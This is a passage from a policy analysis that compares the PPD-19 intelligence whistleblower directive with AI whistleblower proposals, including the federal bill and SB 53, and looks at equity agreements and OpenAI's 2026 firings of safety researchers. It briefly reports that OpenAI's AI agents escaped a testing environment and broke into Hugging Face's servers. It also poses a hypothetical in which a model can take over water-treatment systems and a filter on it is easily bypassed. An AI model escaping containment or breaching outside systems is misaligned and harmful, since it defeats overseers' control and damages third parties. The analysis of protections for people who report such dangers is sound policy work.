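Outside investigators could distinguish between these explanations by reopening a random sample of rejected complaints, but nobody has published such a study. Even counting complaints is difficult. In 2019 Congress ordered a system to notify the Inspector General of the Intelligence Community of whistleblower complaints across the agencies, but it still does not work properly. Fox's office described it in 2026 as a set of manually compiled reports from "the few participating" inspectors general.

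From 1999 to 2009, inspectors general received only ten complaints under the 1998 Act's route to Congress, according to an official report described by Aftergood (2014). That count excludes people who decided to keep quiet. It was probably low because employees did not know about the route or did not trust it, rather than because intelligence agencies had very few serious problems in the decade of the Iraq war and warrantless wiretapping.

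The NSA's non-disclosure agreements may still discourage reports. *NSA's non-disclosure agreements lack whistleblower-rights provisions* (Wagner, 2026) reports an inspector general's finding that the agreements omit the language on whistleblower rights that the law requires. The omission doesn't take away anyone's right to report, but an employee who has signed an agreement with no stated exception could reasonably think that going to an inspector general would break it. Wagner also reported that the Trump administration was considering a standard non-disclosure agreement for the whole government, whose wording would affect far more people.

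### When the reprisal comes from the president

PPD-19 relies on senior officials to restrain the managers below them. It offers much less protection if the president wants the reprisal, because he can dismiss most of the officials who would hear the complaint.

In April 2020, during his first term, President Trump dismissed Michael Atkinson, the Inspector General of the Intelligence Community, who had found the Ukraine complaint to be an urgent concern. Trump told Congress that he no longer had full confidence in Atkinson.

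On January 24, 2025, four days into Trump's second term, the White House dismissed about 17 inspectors general by email, citing "changing priorities". Trump described such dismissals as common. Federal law required him to give Congress 30 days' notice and detailed reasons for each removal, but he had not done so. In September 2025 a federal judge, Ana Reyes, ruled the dismissals unlawful. She did not reinstate the inspectors general, reasoning that Trump could give notice and dismiss them again.

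Those dismissed included the inspectors general of the Departments of Defense, Energy and State, all of whom PPD-19 lists as possible panel members. The Defense inspector general, Robert Storch, had earlier replaced Ellard at the NSA. There is no public evidence that Trump removed them over reprisal cases. But an inspector general who has seen colleagues lose their jobs without notice has more reason to be cautious about a complaint that would embarrass the White House.

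Trump also used his power over clearances directly. On his first day back in office he ordered agencies to revoke the clearances of about 50 former officials. Most had signed a 2020 letter suggesting that Russia might be behind the release of emails from Hunter Biden's laptop, and he accused them in the order of using their intelligence credentials to influence an election. In March 2025 he named more people whose access he said was "no longer in the national interest", including Zaid, who had represented the whistleblower in the Ukraine case. That August the Director of National Intelligence, Tulsi Gabbard, announced that she was revoking the clearances of another 37 current and former officials at Trump's direction. She accused them of politicizing or leaking intelligence, or of seriously breaching professional standards.

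Leaking is a legitimate reason to revoke a clearance, and PPD-19 would not have covered most of these people because they had not made protected disclosures. But the president or the director announced a conclusion about a whole group before anyone outside the chain of command had tested the evidence against each person, and a president could revoke a whistleblower's clearance in the same way.

The directive would do little to protect that whistleblower, because the president can change or revoke it. Her appeal under the 2014 statute would end with the Director of National Intelligence, whom the president can dismiss and who announced the revocations in August 2025.

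Congress could hold hearings or withhold money, but it would have to pass a law to make an agency restore one person's clearance. Her best chance might be a constitutional claim like Zaid's, which won him his order in the district court without relying on any whistleblower law.

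## What can AI whistleblower proposals take from it?

No AI whistleblower proposal is known to cite PPD-19. The proposals draw on other laws, most of which exclude intelligence work, and nobody appears to have compared the proposals with the directive.

### The laws that AI proposals borrow from

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which a working group prepared for Governor Gavin Newsom, takes the Whistleblower Protection Act of 1989 as its model. It touches on intelligence employees in a single remark, noting that they fall outside that law because they have "protections like the Intelligence Community Whistleblower Protection Act". This overstates the protection in the 1998 Act, which has no clear ban on reprisals. The working group also chose not to cover enforcement, where PPD-19 has been weakest, or non-disclosure agreements, though it called both essential.

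Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, imagines the US government building artificial general intelligence (AI that can match people at every cognitive task) in a single project under its control. Staff would have a formal channel for dissent, modeled partly on the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's. At the Commission, a three-person panel, ideally from outside the employee's chain of command, examines technical objections, and a stand-in can speak for an employee who wants to stay anonymous. Hastings-Woodhouse suggests amending the Whistleblower Protection Act and the 2013 law on contractors to protect people who use the channel.

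Those laws would help only if the project were outside the intelligence community. If a president placed it in the NSA, both laws would exclude its staff, who would depend on PPD-19 and the statutes that followed it. But the dissent panel would fill a gap in the directive. The External Review Panel considers only the reprisal, and the directive does not require anyone to determine whether the employee was right about the danger.

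The fullest set of precedents is in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues, 2026), in which the nonprofit AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI) and a think tank analyze the federal bill of that name. The analysis draws on the 1989 Act, the 2013 contractor law and the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which protects employees of public companies who report fraud against shareholders. The senators who wrote Sarbanes-Oxley's whistleblower section complained that the Labor Department had dismissed more than 1,000 of the first 1,600 cases, many because the employee worked for a private subsidiary. Congress extended the protection to subsidiaries' employees in 2010. The analysis could have used the slow extension of protection to intelligence contractors as an equally good example.

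### The federal bill and California's law

Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025 with cosponsors from both parties. It would protect AI companies' employees, former employees and independent contractors who report a violation of federal law connected with AI. It would also protect them if they report a security weakness that might let someone steal a company's models or secret methods, or a "failure to appropriately respond" to a substantial and specific danger to public safety, public health or national security.

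In *Protecting AI Whistleblowers*, Bullock and Arnold (2025), who work at the think tank Institute for Law & AI (LawAI), call the protection for reports of danger the most important part. California's general whistleblower statute, the main existing protection for lab employees, covers only reports of legal violations, and a company can do something very dangerous with a new technology before any law forbids it.

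An employee could take her concern to the Attorney General, a regulator, a law enforcement agency, any member of Congress, or a supervisor or colleague with authority to investigate. If the company punished her, she could file a complaint with the Department of Labor, and she could go to federal court if the department had not decided within 180 days. She would have to show that her report was a contributing factor in the punishment, the same test Congress set for clearance appeals in 2014. If she won, she would get her job back, double back pay with interest, and compensation.

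Gitau and colleagues want Congress to delete the phrase "failure to appropriately respond" from the bill because it would require an employee to prove both that the danger existed and that the company had handled it badly. A company could defend itself by pointing to any response, "however cosmetic or insufficient". PPD-19 supports their argument because it protects reports of a substantial and specific danger without requiring proof of a bad response, even for people who handle state secrets.

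The bill has not become law. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026), in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, report that Grassley and Senator Chris Coons offered nearly identical text in June 2026 as an amendment to the annual defense bill. They also report that a bipartisan draft, the Great American AI Act, has its own whistleblower rules. The House passed its defense bill in July. The Senate voted 50–46 to take up its version, which was too few votes to proceed, and in September POGO expected the two chambers to start negotiating from the House bill and the Senate committee's text. As of early December, there is no public sign that Congress has adopted the amendment.

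California Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in September 2025. The law protects reports of danger only if the danger comes from a "catastrophic risk", one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. The bill as introduced, which LawAI's *How to design AI whistleblower legislation* describes, set the casualty threshold at 100. But late amendments narrowed who qualifies for protection, according to *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025). The final law covers employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents, which leaves out most of a lab's staff.

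| Rule | Whom it protects | Which dangers they may report | To whom | Who enforces it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPD-19 (2012) | Intelligence agencies' employees; for clearances, all government employees and probably contractors' | A substantial and specific danger to public health or safety | Supervisors, inspectors general, the Director of National Intelligence, people they designate; Congress through the 1998 procedure | The agency head, after an inspector general's review and perhaps a panel's |
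| Section 110 (2018, as amended) | Employees of intelligence agencies' contractors | The same | The contracting agency's head and inspector general, the intelligence community's director and inspector general, the congressional intelligence committees, the company's head and responsible supervisors | The president; perhaps a panel |
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act (not enacted) | AI companies' employees, former employees and independent contractors | A failure to respond appropriately to a substantial and specific danger to public safety, public health or national security | The Attorney General, regulators, law enforcement, any member of Congress, supervisors, colleagues who can investigate | The Department of Labor, then a federal court |
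| SB 53 (2025) | Frontier AI developers' employees who work on critical safety risks | A specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk | California's attorney general, federal authorities, supervisors, covered colleagues who can investigate | California's courts |

### One discovery, with and without a clearance

A researcher at a San Francisco lab finds that an unreleased model can, with some prompting, take over the control systems of water-treatment plants. Her managers add a filter, which she bypasses in an afternoon, but they keep the launch date. She warns her supervisor and then a government office, and the lab fires her.

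If she has no clearance and the model is a commercial product, her rights depend first on her job. SB 53 protects her if she works on critical safety risks and reasonably believes that the danger is catastrophic. A product designer who made the same report would not qualify, but California's general statute would protect him if he reasonably believed that the lab was breaking a law. The general statute now covers more than it used to, because SB 53 requires large developers to follow their published safety frameworks, so a launch that violates the framework now breaks the law.

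The federal bill would protect both of them. Under the filter, however, the lab would argue that it had responded appropriately, and the court might have to decide that question before it considered the firing.

If the researcher has a clearance and is adapting the model for the NSA, the rules that grew out of PPD-19 apply to her directly. She cannot send classified test results to California's attorney general, but she can take them to the NSA's inspector general or the congressional intelligence committees. Section 110 prohibits the lab from firing her for doing so, and PPD-19 itself prohibits officials from revoking her clearance in retaliation.

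In some ways the clearance leaves her better off. She does not have to show that the lab responded badly or that the damage could reach $1 billion, and the people who receive her report may read her evidence. But if the lab fires her, she can't sue under Section 110, whereas without the clearance she could have sued under SB 53. The federal bill might let her sue even with the clearance, since Gitau and colleagues mention no exclusion for intelligence work. *Egan* would still be an obstacle if the lab fired her because she had lost her clearance.

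PPD-19's clearance rule may already cover some lab employees. *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* (2026) cites an announcement by the War Department, as the Defense Department now calls itself, that it had agreements with leading AI companies to deploy their technology on classified networks. Company staff who work on those networks would normally need clearances, so the rule would probably cover them.

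When AI lab employees work on government contracts, their protection against dismissal depends on which office signed the contract. An employee on a contract with an ordinary Pentagon office can use the defense contractor law and eventually sue, unless her report concerns an intelligence activity, but an employee on an NSA contract can't. Two people at one lab could therefore run the same tests on the same model and have different rights.

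*Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight* (Vincent, 2026) describes a bill that would set new reporting requirements for large AI contractors. If the bill passes, the Pentagon will learn more from the companies, but it will still need employees willing to tell it when a company's report is wrong.

### Equity and non-disclosure agreements

AI companies have power over their staff through equity, much as agencies do through security clearances. Equity means the shares or similar stakes that make up much of employees' pay. Gitau and colleagues cite self-reported figures showing median pay for an Anthropic engineer of about $557,000 a year, 44 to 57 percent of it in equity. Employees at a private company often can't sell their shares until the company arranges a sale.

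In May 2024 the press revealed that OpenAI was pressing departing employees to agree never to criticize it, even using public facts, or lose equity they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher, refused to sign. Gantt, in *The Fight to Protect AI Whistleblowers*, puts the amount he had at stake at about $1.7 million, while Sayidali and colleagues put it at nearly $2 million. OpenAI apologized and promised not to enforce the terms. In July whistleblowers complained to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) that the company's agreements violated federal whistleblower protections. AIWI knows of no public record showing whether the SEC acted.

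Under the federal bill, an employee's rights "may not be waived or altered by any contract". A company could not enforce a non-disclosure agreement against an employee for making a protected report, but it could still ask her to sign one, and she might believe it prevented her from reporting. The SEC has a stricter rule for reports about securities violations. Imposing an agreement that impedes such reports is unlawful, even if the agreement never silences anyone. Gitau and colleagues want Congress to copy that rule, and the omissions in the NSA's agreements are another reason to do so.

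The bill also does not mention equity. A court might count lost shares as back pay or damages, or it might call their value speculative. Sayidali and colleagues say that one sentence making it unlawful to take back equity in retaliation would remove the doubt. PPD-19 is a good precedent because it explicitly bans reprisals against an employee's clearance, so employees don't have to argue that losing a clearance is a sort of demotion. Equity should also be easier to protect than a clearance, because no ruling like *Egan* stops judges from valuing shares.

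### The dismissals at OpenAI

Around October 1, 2026, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The company cited a "breach of trust" and violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). OpenAI said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* (Nolan, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that at least some of the information concerned the architecture of OpenAI's infrastructure.

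The researchers dispute this. Korbak said the company had told him the problem was how he communicated with METR, an independent nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. OpenAI had asked METR to investigate after OpenAI's AI agents escaped from a testing environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a hub for AI development. Korbak was the company's technical contact for the investigation, and he said talking to METR was his job. The researchers wrote in a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups that Balesni had taken care to remove sensitive details from materials before sharing them.

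Constantin (2026) adds in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* that OpenAI reportedly checked the researchers' personal phones. It found disappearing messages switched on in their chats with Ryan Greenblatt, then at Redwood Research, another safety group. The three say they never gave confidential information to anyone outside the company. On October 29, twenty House Democrats led by Greg Casar asked OpenAI what the researchers had shared and with whom. Outsiders can't tell whose account is right without the messages.

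Even if the researchers are right about everything, no whistleblower law clearly protects them. Bullock wrote that he knew of no law covering disclosures to outside safety organizations, and that there probably shouldn't be one. Neither SB 53 nor the federal bill lists METR as a recipient of disclosures. The federal bill would also protect an employee who assists an investigation connected with a disclosure. Korbak could argue that METR's work was such an investigation, but a court might well limit that protection to official ones.

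PPD-19 suggests a better answer, because its closed list of recipients ends with anyone the listed officials have designated to receive reports. Under a similar rule for companies, OpenAI arguably designated METR when it made Korbak its contact for METR, and he could claim protection for what he told METR about the incident, though not for passing on unrelated secrets. Redwood is a harder case. OpenAI gave both Redwood and METR access for six days after the hack, but a private chat with Redwood outside that arrangement would probably not be protected.

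Evaluators also need protection. Gitau and colleagues point out that evaluators often work under an unpaid partnership between their organization and the lab, so the bill would not cover them if they reported the lab. Gitau and colleagues propose covering anyone a company gives access to a non-public system under a written agreement, and binding every organization with influence over that person's work. Otherwise, the law could bind an evaluator's employer, such as METR, but not the lab, such as OpenAI. The 2018 contractor rule had a similar flaw at first, because it did not bind agency officials.

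### Approved channels or wider disclosure?

There are good reasons to limit who may receive a report. LawAI warns that if a law protected every disclosure, a company could get a rival's models by hiring an employee who had access to them. Published details of a dangerous capability could also help someone reproduce it. Federal law already gives immunity to an employee who discloses a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer to report a suspected violation of law. That immunity does not cover reports of a danger that breaks no law, so Congress would need to widen it to match the AI bill.

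The argument for wider disclosure is that approved channels can fail. According to the House Democrats' letter, two OpenAI employees warned executives months before the Hugging Face breach that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models in testing. The executives replied that tests had to move fast to ship the models on time. A ban on reprisals does not make managers act on the warnings they receive.

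Gitau and colleagues would protect an employee who goes public if a report has produced no result, if the danger is imminent and serious, or if she reasonably believes reporting would be futile. The protection would not cover classified information. The civil service law already lets most federal employees take unclassified evidence to a newspaper, although Gitau and colleagues call protection for going directly to the public unprecedented in the United States.

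PPD-19's record is a warning against relying only on a closed list of approved recipients, though part of the problem was that no judge could review the outcome. The federal AI bill would let an employee go to any member of Congress and eventually to court, which makes protection for going to the press less urgent. Nobody can retract the details of a dangerous capability once they are public, so it makes sense to add vetted evaluators such as METR to the list first, and to protect public disclosure only for imminent dangers and for warnings that officials have ignored. A public body should choose the evaluators, because a company could remove one as soon as it disliked what the evaluator was learning.

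Someone also has to handle the reports. LawAI recommends a government office or hotline, ideally run by an agency experienced in handling sensitive AI information securely. *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies* (Beri and Baker, 2026) examines whistleblowers from 15 industries and concludes that a program works better if it pays rewards, accepts anonymous reports, advises people before they come forward and has enough staff and money. Everyone it studied did speak up, so the cases are weaker evidence about what would persuade people who stay silent.
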